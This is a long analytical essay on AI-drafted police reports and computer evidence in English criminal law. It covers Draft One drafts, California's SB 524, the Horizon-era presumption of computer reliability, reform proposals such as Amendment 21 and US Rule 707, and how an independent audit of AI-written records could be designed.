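Axon offers the draft-keeping feature only to American police, according to the May 2026 version of the guide. Before using Draft One in live cases, Essex and Kent would therefore need another way to keep drafts. Axon itself might hold useful information, because Axon (2025) described a process in which an LLM compares Draft One's text with the officer's final report and the company stores the resulting assessments. A defence lawyer could ask the police whether such an assessment exists for her client's case.

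### California and Utah

The new feature is an obvious response to American law. According to the user guide, it supports legislation requiring police to keep original drafts, as California's SB 524 does. The governor signed SB 524 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Utah passed a less demanding law, SB 180, earlier in 2025, and it took effect that May.

Utah requires a disclaimer on any report that an LLM wholly or partly wrote, according to the EFF. California's SB 524, codified at Penal Code section 13663, requires police agencies to have a policy under which each report names every AI program used and prominently states: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."

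Utah and California also require the officer to vouch for the report. In Utah she certifies that she has checked it for accuracy, and in California she signs to verify that she has reviewed it and that the facts are true and correct. The protection in both states depends on whether she notices the errors, though California's wording sounds stronger. In Carnegie Mellon experiments described by the Federation of American Scientists, experienced officers correcting prewritten reports missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. These officers had no training in editing AI text, but the same is probably true of many who use it at work.

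Only California requires police to keep the first draft, and they must keep it as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage it worked from. The EFF welcomed the retention rule because it would let judges and defence lawyers readily see which parts of a report the officer wrote. In a press release from the California State Senate, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argued that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

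California's law would give a defendant notice that AI was used, the first draft, and the information needed to request the right recording. It does not require police to keep prompts, later edits or the software version. It also covers only AI that drafts reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who pastes typed notes into a chatbot. Under the law, a draft is not the officer's own statement. This makes sense because she did not write it, but it makes it harder for the defence to present the draft as her earlier, inconsistent account.

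England and Wales have no equivalent of either state's label. The English Code's rule on drafts is arguably broader than California's, because it covers any draft of a witness statement that differs from the final version, not just the first draft. But the Code doesn't mention AI, and a busy officer is much more likely to follow a rule that does.

### One omitted remark

Suppose the householder at the doorstep tells the officer on camera that the man pushed her. Ten minutes later, in the kitchen and out of the man's hearing, she adds, "Actually, I think I tripped on the step." An LLM drafts her witness statement from the recording. The draft includes the push but omits her correction. She is upset and signs it without noticing the omission. Police charge the man with assault, and he pleads not guilty.

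If the police have kept the recording, he has a good chance of finding and challenging the error. The disclosure officer should list the footage, and the prosecutor should start by presuming that the defence is entitled to it. His lawyer needs to play the whole recording, including the part from the kitchen, to hear the remark. She can then ask the householder about it at trial, if the prosecutor has not already dropped the case. She doesn't need the prompt, the first draft or an expert, or even to know that an LLM wrote the statement.

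Suppose the audio is lost because the camera failed to upload the recording properly after the software had transcribed it. The remark is probably in the transcript, if that survives. If the transcript is lost too, the man will have great difficulty challenging the omission. He never heard the remark and the signed statement looks complete, so he does not know that anything is missing.

The first draft would not help him, because the LLM had already left the remark out, so comparing the draft with the signed statement would show no suspicious deletion. If the LLM had included the remark and the officer had deleted it, the first draft could be the best evidence in the case. A rule like California's can therefore reveal what an officer deleted, but not what the LLM left out.

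The defendant would have to hope that another officer's camera picked up the remark, or that the householder repeats it in court. The officer who heard it may have forgotten it, especially after reading a draft that left it out. The defendant's lawyer could ask the judge to exclude the statement or stop the case because the police had lost the recording, but the lawyer could not say what the recording would have proved.

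If the statement had included an invented sentence saying that the defendant slammed the door, he could at least have denied it. He would have read it, known it was wrong and asked his lawyer where it came from.

### AI and unused material

The same problem arises on a much larger scale when AI sorts the material the prosecution does not plan to use. In July 2026 the Home Office published *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), a response to a review of disclosure by the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC. Keir Starmer's government, which ended later that year, accepted 35 of Fisher's 45 recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026).

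The government promised to amend the Code to make clear that police can use technology to find relevant material and pick out items that might meet the disclosure test, and that prosecutors can use it to review large volumes of those items, without anyone having to look at every item by hand. It also supported using AI to help write the schedules, starting with pilots, and wanted to allow "metadata schedules", which list files by details such as their dates and senders. PoliceAI's pilots of summarising tools are part of the same reforms, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*.

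Some police have already tried software that could do part of this work. *AI in disclosure*, an article by the defence law firm Lewis Nedas, notes that Avon and Somerset Police approved a pilot in 2024 of Söze, which searches through calls, messages and documents. The firm presumes that police could use it for disclosure as well as investigation.

A mistake at this stage is hard to catch because the defence normally sees only a description of an item. Suppose the householder changes her account later in the doorstep recording, but an AI tool summarises the recording for the schedule as "householder describes argument and push". The disclosure officer relies on the summary, and the prosecutor sees nothing in it that helps the defence. The summary contains no false statement, and a defence lawyer who reads it has no particular reason to suspect that it leaves anything out.

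Spot checks are also bad at finding a single missing item. Suppose a tool sets aside 100,000 messages on a complainant's phone as irrelevant, and one of them would clear the defendant. An officer who reads 1,000 of those messages at random has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. By contrast, she could check every sentence of a two-page statement against a recording in an afternoon.

### The case for using AI anyway

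People reviewing documents by hand also miss things, and they cannot review everything in the largest cases. The Home Office says the average fraud case involves more than 4 million documents. At one minute per document, one officer would need about 40 years of full-time work. The Home Office acknowledges that the quality of schedules varies significantly between forces and agencies. A good LLM might catch the remark in the kitchen that a tired officer could easily overlook while writing her five-hundredth description of the day.

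The government also argues that faster sorting would get relevant material to the defence sooner. This could matter to someone deciding whether to plead guilty. Its announcement relies heavily on an estimate that officers spent 532,000 hours in one year on disclosure work and case files for cases the CPS then decided not to pursue. The estimate is good evidence of wasted time, but it does not show how often people miss helpful material or whether AI would miss less. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for criminal disclosure in England and Wales.

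The Home Office proposed several safeguards. Officers and prosecutors would remain responsible for decisions, and pilots would test AI-assisted schedules in working conditions before wider use. A protocol covering police, prosecutors and other agencies would set expectations for testing and record-keeping, so that outsiders could audit how police had used a tool. A national forum on the technology would include representatives of defence lawyers and judges. Police chiefs, the CPS and the government had already worked out a joint procedure for using AI in investigations.

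These plans are sensible, but most were still promises in July 2026, and the summarising tools were due to spread nationally the following year. The proposal most useful to an individual defendant, Fisher's "Intensive Disclosure Regime", was among the least certain. In the most complex cases, the prosecution would give the court full details of how it had set up and operated its tools, and a judge could decide whether the defence should have access to them. The government committed only to exploring a pilot. An ordinary assault case like the one at the doorstep would probably not qualify.

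Fisher also recommended that an officer in each Crown Court case certify the steps taken to ensure that any advanced technology was correctly configured and competently operated. After police and prosecutors raised concerns about personal certification, the government preferred to refer to organisation-wide assurance processes. Those concerns are understandable, since section 69 certificates proved so little. But organisation-wide assurance, like Horizon's good overall record, cannot show whether the tool missed something in a particular case.

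The defence could still object to how the prosecution had searched, but Fisher wanted it to object as early as possible and to relate its objections to the issues in the defence statement, the document in which a defendant sets out her case. Lawyers need time and money to do this early. Since 2021 the government has paid for some legal aid work before charge, but it admits that few lawyers claim the money.

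Late objections could also become harder. The government planned to ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee to have judges consider why a section 8 request was late, and how far the defence had engaged with the prosecution's disclosure plan, before allowing it. It also saw value in stopping either side from raising a new disclosure issue at trial without good cause. Defence lawyers sometimes cause needless delay by asking for material late. But a defendant may learn only when the officer gives evidence that an LLM wrote the statement or summarised the footage, and a judge should accept that as good cause.

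## What could replace the presumption?

The Ministry of Justice asked for suggestions in January 2025. In September 2026 it was still promising, on its web page, a summary of the replies "in due course". Peers, lawyers and researchers have proposed several replacements for the presumption. Most would have helped a Horizon defendant at least a little. They would help much less with a police report that an LLM drafted and an officer signed, because most of them apply to evidence from computers, and a court treats the signed report as the officer's evidence.

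### The call for evidence

The Ministry of Justice asked five main questions: whether the presumption was fit for purpose and how hard it was to rebut, where else people had to certify software as reliable, what a practical replacement would be, how to define computer evidence, and what else it should consider. It also asked whether there were enough qualified experts for a solution that needed them.

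People who had argued about section 69 for decades sent replies. Mason mentions a joint submission by Alistair Kelman and James Christie. The Law Commission had cited Kelman's work in the 1990s, and Christie later accused the Commission of misrepresenting it.

The ministry proposed to change the rule only for evidence that software generates. Its examples were accounting programs such as Horizon, software that detects fraud or plagiarism, and automated reports based on what people enter into devices, such as the handheld ones hospital staff use to record dealings with patients. It would keep the rule for evidence that a device merely captures or records, in which it included messages and emails, photographs and video, breathalyser readouts, and reports of what police have extracted from a phone.

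This distinction works well for a text message, but the last two exclusions are odd. A breathalyser calculates a result from a measurement rather than recording a number that already exists. There may be good reasons to exclude it, since courts hear many drink-driving cases and ministers approve the machines, but those reasons have nothing to do with recording. A phone extraction report also depends on software to interpret the stored data, and a fault could attach the wrong time or sender to a genuine message.

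An unsigned AI-written summary of body-camera footage would fall within the reform because, as in the hospital example, software turns what people said into a report. But the ministry did not explain what happens once an officer signs the summary. A court would then normally treat the text as the officer's own statement, so the reform would probably not apply, even though software wrote the sentence about the slammed door.

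Parliament could instead define software-generated evidence by whether a person or a program composed the words. An LLM's draft would then still count as software-generated after an officer signed it. This would be fairer to defendants, but it would create borderline cases, such as an officer who rewrites half the draft, or a program that only transcribes her dictation. A court could settle many of these by comparing the signed report with the LLM's first draft, if the police had kept it.

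### Bringing back section 69

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill. As Parallel Parliament records, it would have reinstated section 69 and repealed the provision that abolished it. According to its explanatory statement, prosecutors would have had to offer "a reasonable demonstration of the reliability of any relevant hardware and software". The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment, arguing in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that the spread of AI and deepfakes made the change more important.

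The explanatory statement described a stricter requirement than section 69 had imposed in practice. Unless Parliament provided otherwise, courts would probably follow the old cases, which had made the section easy to satisfy. An assurance from a Fujitsu employee would then often be enough. Defendants would also have to satisfy the section when they needed to use someone else's computer records.

Section 69 would be even less useful against an LLM's mistakes, because an LLM can invent a slammed door while operating properly.

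### Would a stricter rule stop the courts?

The justice minister Baroness Levitt, a former judge and prosecutor, accepted that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants, but objected to the breadth of the amendment. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*, she lists some of the computer evidence that criminal courts receive every day: text messages, email chains, social media posts, vehicle licensing printouts, GP records and criminal records from the police national computer. If someone had to prove that all this was reliable, she said, the courts might come to a standstill.

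The government had already warned, in an official response from April 2024, that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent and that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, quotes this response in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. She replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it cannot be allowed "to remain above the law".

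Levitt's objection works well against a rule that requires a certificate for every text message, even one the defendant agrees she sent. Section 69 did not bring the courts to a halt in the 1980s and 1990s, but it could waste days of a long trial, and there is far more digital evidence now. The objection is much weaker against a rule that requires proof only when somebody has a reason to dispute the evidence.

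The minister also suggested a narrower rule, saying she could see "a very different case" for changing the law where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. That would cover most Horizon prosecutions and target the cases in which a false output does the most harm. But the rule is hard to apply when a defendant is deciding whether to plead guilty, because nobody has yet ruled on which evidence is decisive. It also would not cover a signed AI-written statement if courts continued to treat it as the officer's evidence.

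### Amendment 21

Chakrabarti returned with a better draft on 10 March 2026. Amendment 21, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, would have abolished the presumption and allowed a court to admit computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenges it;
- the court thinks nobody could reasonably challenge it;
- the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable.

Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence and to list what a judge should consider when deciding how reliable it was and how much weight to give it.

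This answers most of the minister's objection. A text message that the defendant admits sending needs no proof. A defendant who merely observes that computers sometimes go wrong would probably not be able to demand proof either. But a sub-postmaster who disputes a shortfall could require the prosecution to satisfy the judge that the figure is reliable.

The risk in the second situation is that a judge who already thought Horizon robust might decide that nobody could reasonably challenge its figures. The amendment's effect would therefore have depended heavily on the rules of court, especially on whether they entitled the defendant to see the fault records before she had to explain her challenge.

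Amendment 21 suits LLMs better than section 69 because it concerns the reliability of the evidence rather than the condition of the machine. Peers had tried this before. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones explains that an amendment to that bill had shifted its focus from the reliability of computers to the evidence they produce. Under such a rule, a prosecutor could not answer a question about the slammed door by proving that the software had run normally.

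The amendment covered anything "produced by or obtained from a computerised device or system". An earlier proposal was even broader. It defined a computer as "any device capable of performing mathematical or logical instructions" (reproduced in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*), which would include a pocket calculator. A broad definition matters less if only disputed evidence needs proof.

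A court could still decide that a signed report came from the officer rather than from a computerised system. It could also admit evidence simply because nobody had challenged it, which is fair only if the defendant knows what there is to challenge.

### The minister's alternative

Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. Before the March debate, Levitt had met several of the peers who supported Amendment 21, and Lord Arbuthnot came away expecting her to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. Judging by the debate, Levitt offered new rules and further discussions but did not agree to abolish the presumption. Chakrabarti trusted the amendment's other sponsors to accept Levitt's invitation to stay involved, and said that "the devil will be in the detail of the rules and the CPS guidance". The guidance she meant may have been about prosecutors' use of rap music as evidence, the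 subject of her other amendment.

Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but complained that her approach would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", according to Parallel Parliament. He also asked her to pursue the matter in the civil courts' rules, which would have been relevant to Lee Castleton. Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and wanted a more careful review of the presumption afterwards.

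In May 2026 the committee that writes the criminal rules approved draft changes on computer evidence and hearsay, for ministers to discuss with the peers. The Bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, according to UK Parliament. The government's July 2026 paper on disclosure was a response to a different review, not to the call for evidence. The Starmer government ended later that year, and its successor will have to decide how far to honour Levitt's offer.

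New procedural rules could require a prosecutor to name the computer system that produced an important figure, state what she has done to find out about its faults, and give the defence time to respond. They could also require her to state whether software drafted any part of a witness statement. That would take very little work, and defendants often have no other way to find out. But procedural rules probably could not abolish a common law presumption.

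Changing the hearsay rules might help less than Arbuthnot hoped. According to Parallel Parliament, he argued in February that evidence derived from a computer is hearsay. The CPS's view is that only some computer evidence is. But much of Horizon's data came from what branch staff keyed in, so it would count as hearsay even on the CPS's view. A court could usually still admit it under the exception for business documents.

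### Fault records first

In 2020, after a justice minister invited suggestions, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer specialists proposed a two-stage procedure. At the first stage, a party relying on a computer's output would routinely disclose documents about how the system's owner managed it, including the log of known errors, any audits, the security standards, and records of how the owner handled error reports and software changes. If the documents gave reason to doubt the output, the party would have to prove at the second stage that the faults had not affected it.

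The 2020 proposal addresses the main failure in the Horizon cases, because it would have required the Post Office to produce the log of known errors without waiting for the right request. The cost would also be tolerable, since a bank, for example, could prepare most of the documents once for each system and update them instead of starting again for every trial. But a dishonest or careless system owner could still supply an incomplete log, so courts would need to impose serious penalties for incomplete disclosure.

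The proposal needs changes for an LLM, because an error log may not show that the model invented a sentence. The useful documents would be the source recording, the prompt, the first draft and the results of any testing.

### Assurances and hierarchies

In February, Arbuthnot asked the minister about a "system of assurances" that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, had suggested in its reply to the call for evidence. Levitt answered that the government was evaluating exactly that.

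Under one form of assurance, the owner of a computer system would have it assessed regularly against an agreed standard, and a court would accept the assessment unless there was a reason to doubt it. This resembles the official standards that Stephen Castell recommended before the repeal of section 69. Regular assessment would spare courts from examining the same bank's software in hundreds of cases. Unlike the presumption, it would also give them some reason to trust a system.

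The value of an assurance depends on who gives it and what they have checked. The Post Office assured courts for years that Horizon was robust. An independent assessor might have found many of the bugs, but even a good assessment describes the system as a whole. It would not show that a particular branch had lost money or that a man had slammed a door. Courts should therefore treat an assurance as a reason to admit undisputed evidence quickly, but only as a starting point when somebody disputes the evidence.

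PROBabLE Futures suggests replacing the term "computer evidence" with "digital evidence" and, for the direct output of a computer process, "software-generated digital evidence". It also sets out a hierarchy, from rule-based or regulated systems, through semi-automated technologies, to complex AI that works with probabilities. A court could use it to demand more proof for more complex systems. That makes sense for an LLM, whose errors are harder to trace than those of a program that follows fixed rules.

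But complexity is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. Horizon was an accounting program that followed rules, so it would presumably rank near the simple end of the hierarchy. A court that scrutinised it less for that reason would repeat the mistake behind the convictions. The hierarchy would be more useful if the court also considered how much of the case depended on the output. The word "direct" is also a problem, because an AI-written report that an officer has edited and signed is arguably no longer a direct output.

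### France, Germany and India

On the day of the March debate, Levitt sent Arbuthnot a letter about the law in other countries. According to Arbuthnot's summary, France requires digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before anyone relies on their output, and India requires parties to authenticate evidence through a strict statutory process. He pointed out that criminal justice in these countries had "not ground to a halt".

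This is a fair reply to the claim that any stricter rule would stop the courts from working. It does not show that these countries would have avoided the Horizon scandal, since the three requirements serve different purposes. Proof that nobody has altered a record helps against tampering, but it does not show that the figures were correct when they were recorded.

Saxena (2026), in *How Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam Has Transformed Digital Evidence*, argues that India's 2023 evidence Act made significant changes. The Act relies on certificates and hash values. A hash value is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file will almost certainly change the code. A matching hash value could prove that a Horizon printout was the one Fujitsu had extracted, or that nobody had edited a police report since the officer signed it. It would not show whether the shortfall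 was real or whether the man slammed the door.

The Indian Act also requires the computer to have been operating properly, a condition very like section 69's. A prosecutor relying on an LLM's output could satisfy that condition for the same reason as in England.

Other countries are less strict. In May 2026 a South African court considered phone records for which the prosecution had called no witness from the network, Vodacom. According to Polity's *The witness you may not need* (2026), the court confirmed that such records may count as real evidence instead of hearsay, depending on how the system creates them. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that Ontario, Canada, is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November 2026.

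### America's proposed Rule 707

US federal courts already have a test for expert witnesses, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. An expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets this test. But a party might avoid the test by offering a machine's output without an expert, for example through a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works.

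Rule 707 would close this gap. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) put out a first version for public comment. That version applied the Rule 702 test to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, but exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

Many people thought this went too far. AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" covered far more than machine learning and that the exemption would not solve the problem. The American Bar Association thought the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Even the criminal defence lawyers' association, NACDL (2026), had reservations and asked the committee to pause. Others, including the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI output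 without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May. The new version covers only AI, which it defines as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The party offering the evidence would have to give reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The revision drops the exemption for simple instruments, but the rule would not apply to facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof.

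The committee made this revision in response to a reasonable complaint about breadth, but it probably excludes programs like Horizon, whose records were used to convict the sub-postmasters. The first version might have covered a disputed shortfall, because an accountant who worked out what a branch should hold could be testifying as an expert. But Horizon added and subtracted transactions, which is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision under the revised version.

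Rule 707 would not cover most AI-written police reports either. An officer who describes what she saw is not giving expert testimony, so an LLM's description of the same events is not equivalent to expert testimony. The rule might apply if an LLM concluded from a video that someone's injuries were consistent with strangling and the prosecution offered that conclusion without an expert witness.

The committee's draft notes would still be useful in England. They tell judges to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. A tool that discards its drafts would do badly on the first three. The notes also suggest warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine", which an English judge could do without new legislation.

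The committee drafted a separate rule for deepfakes. Someone who claims that AI fabricated an item would first need enough evidence to support that finding, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee sensibly did not want to require proof that every video is genuine, but the draft has the same weakness as the English presumption, because the challenger needs evidence before the other side has to prove anything. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents had dealt with a deepfake issue.

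Neither rule is in force. On 7 May the committee decided not to publish the revised Rule 707 for comment until it had heard from technical experts. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments* (2026) lists the rules that federal officials put out for comment in August, and the revised rule is not among them. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the two drafts are necessary. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form.

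### How the options compare

The table applies each option to a disputed Horizon shortfall and to a police summary that an LLM wrote and an officer signed. The last column lists the cases where the option would create work for little benefit.

| Option | Horizon shortfall | Signed AI-written summary | Needless burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored section 69 | Caught on paper, but a routine assurance might be enough | Missed, because the LLM can work properly and still be wrong | Heavy: undisputed messages, records and printouts |
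| A rule for cases resting solely or mainly on computer evidence | Caught at trial, but perhaps not before a guilty plea | Missed if the court treats it as the officer's evidence | Light |
| Amendment 21 | Caught if the judge accepts that the challenge is reasonable | Caught only if the defence objects and the court treats it as computer evidence | Light |
| New Criminal Procedure Rules | Could bring out faults earlier, but the presumption remains | Caught if prosecutors must disclose the use of an LLM | Light if limited to important or disputed evidence |
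| Two-stage disclosure | Caught if the fault log is honest | Partly caught, if disclosure includes the recording and first draft | Moderate: owners of reliable systems must keep files ready |
| Assurances | Caught only if the assessor is independent and finds the fault | May reveal how often the tool errs, but not whether this summary is true | Moderate: small suppliers must pay for assessments |
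| PROBabLE Futures' hierarchy | May be missed as a simple system | Caught if a signed draft still counts as software-generated | Moderate: complex systems used for minor points |
| Revised Rule 707 | Probably missed | Mostly missed | Moderate: experts for AI output that nobody seriously doubts |

When a new rule applies matters as much as the test it sets. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so a rule that applied only at trial would have come too late for them. Two-stage disclosure and new procedural rules could help such defendants, but only if they received the information before entering a plea. Timing matters for AI-written summaries too, because most criminal cases end in a guilty plea and the defendant may see little more than the summary before deciding how to plead.

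The best replacement for the presumption in a case like Horizon would probably combine Amendment 21 with the 2020 proposal. Courts would admit undisputed computer evidence without proof that it was reliable. A defendant who disputed an important figure would first get the fault records, and the prosecution would then have to satisfy the court that the figure was reliable. This would have made it much harder for the Post Office to prosecute, while adding very little work for a prosecutor whose phone log was agreed.

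An AI-written summary needs a different and in some ways simpler rule. The prosecutor would have to disclose that an LLM had drafted the text, whoever signed it. If the defence disputed a sentence, the prosecution would have to support it with the source recording or with a witness who remembered the event independently of the draft. For the slammed door, the prosecution might play thirty seconds of video. If the recording no longer existed and the officer could not remember the door, the court should normally exclude the sentence.

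Even this rule would not catch the householder's missing remark that she might have tripped. Somebody would still have to play the whole recording.

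## What would an independent audit of AI-written police records have to show?

An audit would have to test whether no more than a stated share of finished records contain a material error when officers use a particular version of a tool for a particular task and review its drafts as they normally do. A material error is one that could affect a decision in the case, such as whether to charge someone or how a defendant pleads. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for any police tool.

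The claim has to name the tool and the task because error rates vary with both. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon found this when they produced police reports with three kinds of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The ethics committee that reviewed the Essex and Kent tests of Draft One took a similar view in the ecda minutes: "Testing in one area doesn't apply to all." The claim is about finished records because prosecutors and courts rely on those, not on the drafts.

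The police also have to state the acceptable rate before testing starts. Otherwise they can decide that whatever rate the audit produces is good enough. VinciWorks reported Alex Murray's standard as "beyond reasonable doubt", but nobody can test a tool against that until he turns it into a number.

The most detailed British advice on testing came out of a workshop that PROBabLE Futures, police chiefs and the Home Office held in November 2025. Over a day and a half, participants discussed how to evaluate police LLMs and tried out real systems for translating audio from a suspect's phone, transcribing a vulnerable victim's interview, summarising body-worn video and briefing an officer taking over a case. *Don’t Let AI Do the Policing*, a brief by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues published in May 2026, draws 20 recommendations from the workshop. It gives no error rates for the systems, so it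 can guide the design of an audit but can't replace one.

### Choosing the records

The auditors should choose the records themselves, at random, from everything officers wrote with the tool over a period such as three months. If the force chooses them, the sample will probably contain too many tidy reports. The sample should also cover many officers, because 300 reports by ten officers would mostly measure how carefully those ten check drafts.

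Some recordings will be missing. The auditors can't replace the affected records with others, because cameras may fail more often during struggles or in heavy rain, when drafts are also likely to be worse. They should report how many records they could not check and what the error rate would be if all of those were wrong.

Ogbonna and colleagues recommend using real police recordings where possible, since artificial or very clean ones can hide errors. One workshop participant said that regional accents, shouting, whispering, background noise and several people talking affect transcription. An audit should report separate results for such conditions, and for people who speak other languages. An overall error rate of 1% could mean 5% for the tenth of records that involve a strong accent and just over 0.5% for everyone else.

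Recordings chosen for their difficulty are also worth testing, because they reveal how a tool fails. But the auditors should keep them out of the random sample, or the overall error rate will look higher than it is.

### Comparing the record with the recording

The comparison could work like this:

1. Two reviewers who have seen neither the draft nor the finished record each watch the recording and list the facts that matter to the case. A third settles any disagreement.
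2. They compare the finished record with the list, and return to the recording to check anything in the record that the list lacks.
3. They count inventions, omissions and changes of meaning separately.
4. Lawyers grade each error by its possible effect on the case.

The order matters most for omissions. In the doorstep case, the householder says in the kitchen that she may have tripped. A reviewer who has already read a tidy account of the push could easily overlook that remark, whereas one who starts with the recording would write it down. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), the statutory code for forensic work in England and Wales, suggests a similar precaution, that a second practitioner confirm an interpretation without knowing the first one's result. The Essex committee suggested that an uninvolved officer watch the footage and then assess the report,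 which is the right order, although a colleague is not independent.

A finished record can properly include details that are not in the recording, such as the smell of alcohol on someone's breath. Auditors need the first draft to tell an officer's own observation from something the LLM made up. In June 2026, AI drafts were not being kept in the Essex and Kent tests, though Essex Police was working with Axon to change that.

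Automatic scores cannot replace this work. The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A lost "never" counts the same as any other lost word. A workshop participant remarked that the wrong 5% of a transcript could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous", while a worse score might reflect only missing ums and ahs. Other standard scores measure how closely a text resembles a reference version, not the effect of a mistake. Ogbonna and colleagues therefore want evaluators to give more weight to errors that could do more harm.

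Grading that harm takes judgement. In one of the Carnegie Mellon tests, the AI was given the fact that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, with no reason stated, and it wrote that the victim had refused to go. The error could be trivial, or it could help a defence lawyer argue that the injuries were slight. Prosecutors and defence lawyers should grade the errors together, using criteria agreed beforehand, and count errors that help the defendant as well as those that harm her.

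The audit also needs a baseline, because officers make mistakes too. Ideally, the auditors would compare two records of the same incident, one that an officer wrote without AI and one that another officer produced by reviewing an AI draft. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird did a partial version of this comparison in Hertfordshire. For four closed cases, they compared the statements officers had already written with statements that ADA generated afterwards.

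### How many records?

Suppose, for illustration, that auditors check 300 randomly chosen records and find no material error. They can say with 95% confidence that the error rate across all the tool's records is below about 1%, but they can't say that it is much lower. If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 records without a material error would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

If a random sample of *n* records contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It is slightly less accurate for small samples, so the table uses rounded figures from the exact calculation.

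| Records checked, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Faulty records this would allow in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 14,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The first row matches the size of the Essex review of old cases, and the second shows why separate results for each group require many more records. If 30 of the 300 records involve a strong accent and all 30 are clean, the auditors still know little about how the tool performs for people with strong accents. To support a limit of 1% for each of five groups, they would need about 300 clean records from each, or 1,500 in all.

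Real audits will probably find some errors, so they will need larger samples. With one material error, supporting a limit of 1% takes about 470 records instead of 300. The auditors must also fix the sample size in advance. If they keep adding records until the tool passes, a bad tool has many chances to pass by luck, and the actual confidence is lower than 95%.

An audit needs even larger samples to compare the tool with officers. If officers' reports had a true error rate of 2% and reviewed AI drafts had a rate of 1%, the audit would need about 2,300 separate reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A much smaller study might find no significant difference, and a supplier could then advertise the tool as being as accurate as officers, even though the study was too small to tell.

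### Testing the officers' review

Suppose officers use a tool to draft 100,000 records, and 1,000 of the drafts contain a material error. If the officers catch 70% of these, 300 faulty records remain. If a better model halves the number of faulty drafts to 500, but officers come to trust it and catch only 40%, 300 faulty records still remain. A force that tested only the drafts would report a large improvement even though defendants were no better off.

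The most direct way to measure how well officers review drafts is to plant errors in them. The auditors insert mistakes into drafts they have already checked against the recordings, then give the drafts to officers for their usual review. Because the auditors know where every mistake is, they can work out what share the officers catch. If officers catch 140 of 200 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, give or take about six percentage points. The margin is wider if only a few officers took part.

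The planted errors have to resemble the ones an LLM makes. In the doorstep report, the auditors might add the slammed door, delete the householder's remark about tripping, or reverse the order of a push and a threat. The Carnegie Mellon researchers used these three types of error in their experiments with officers. The Federation of American Scientists suspects that the errors Draft One can plant are too unlike an LLM's real mistakes to be very effective, and an audit that used such errors would make review look better than it is.

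Auditors should plant errors only in closed cases or training exercises, because a planted error that slipped through in a live case would be fabricated evidence. However, officers who know they are in an exercise may read more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift. Where forces keep first drafts, auditors can check for this by counting how many of the tool's own errors survived review in the random sample. If officers catch 90% of errors in the exercise and 60% in ordinary work, auditors should rely on the 60% figure.

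An audit should also record how long review takes. Ogbonna and colleagues warn against treating time saved as a sign of success, because officers may be working faster by accepting whatever the LLM writes.

### Updates and past cases

An audit of one version of a model provides little evidence about the next. A supplier might change the model so that it invents less, but the new version might leave more out. The Forensic Science Regulator addresses a similar problem in laboratories by requiring a risk assessment for even a minor change to a method. A change that could influence the results requires a new validation, the Regulator's term for showing that a method is fit for its purpose.

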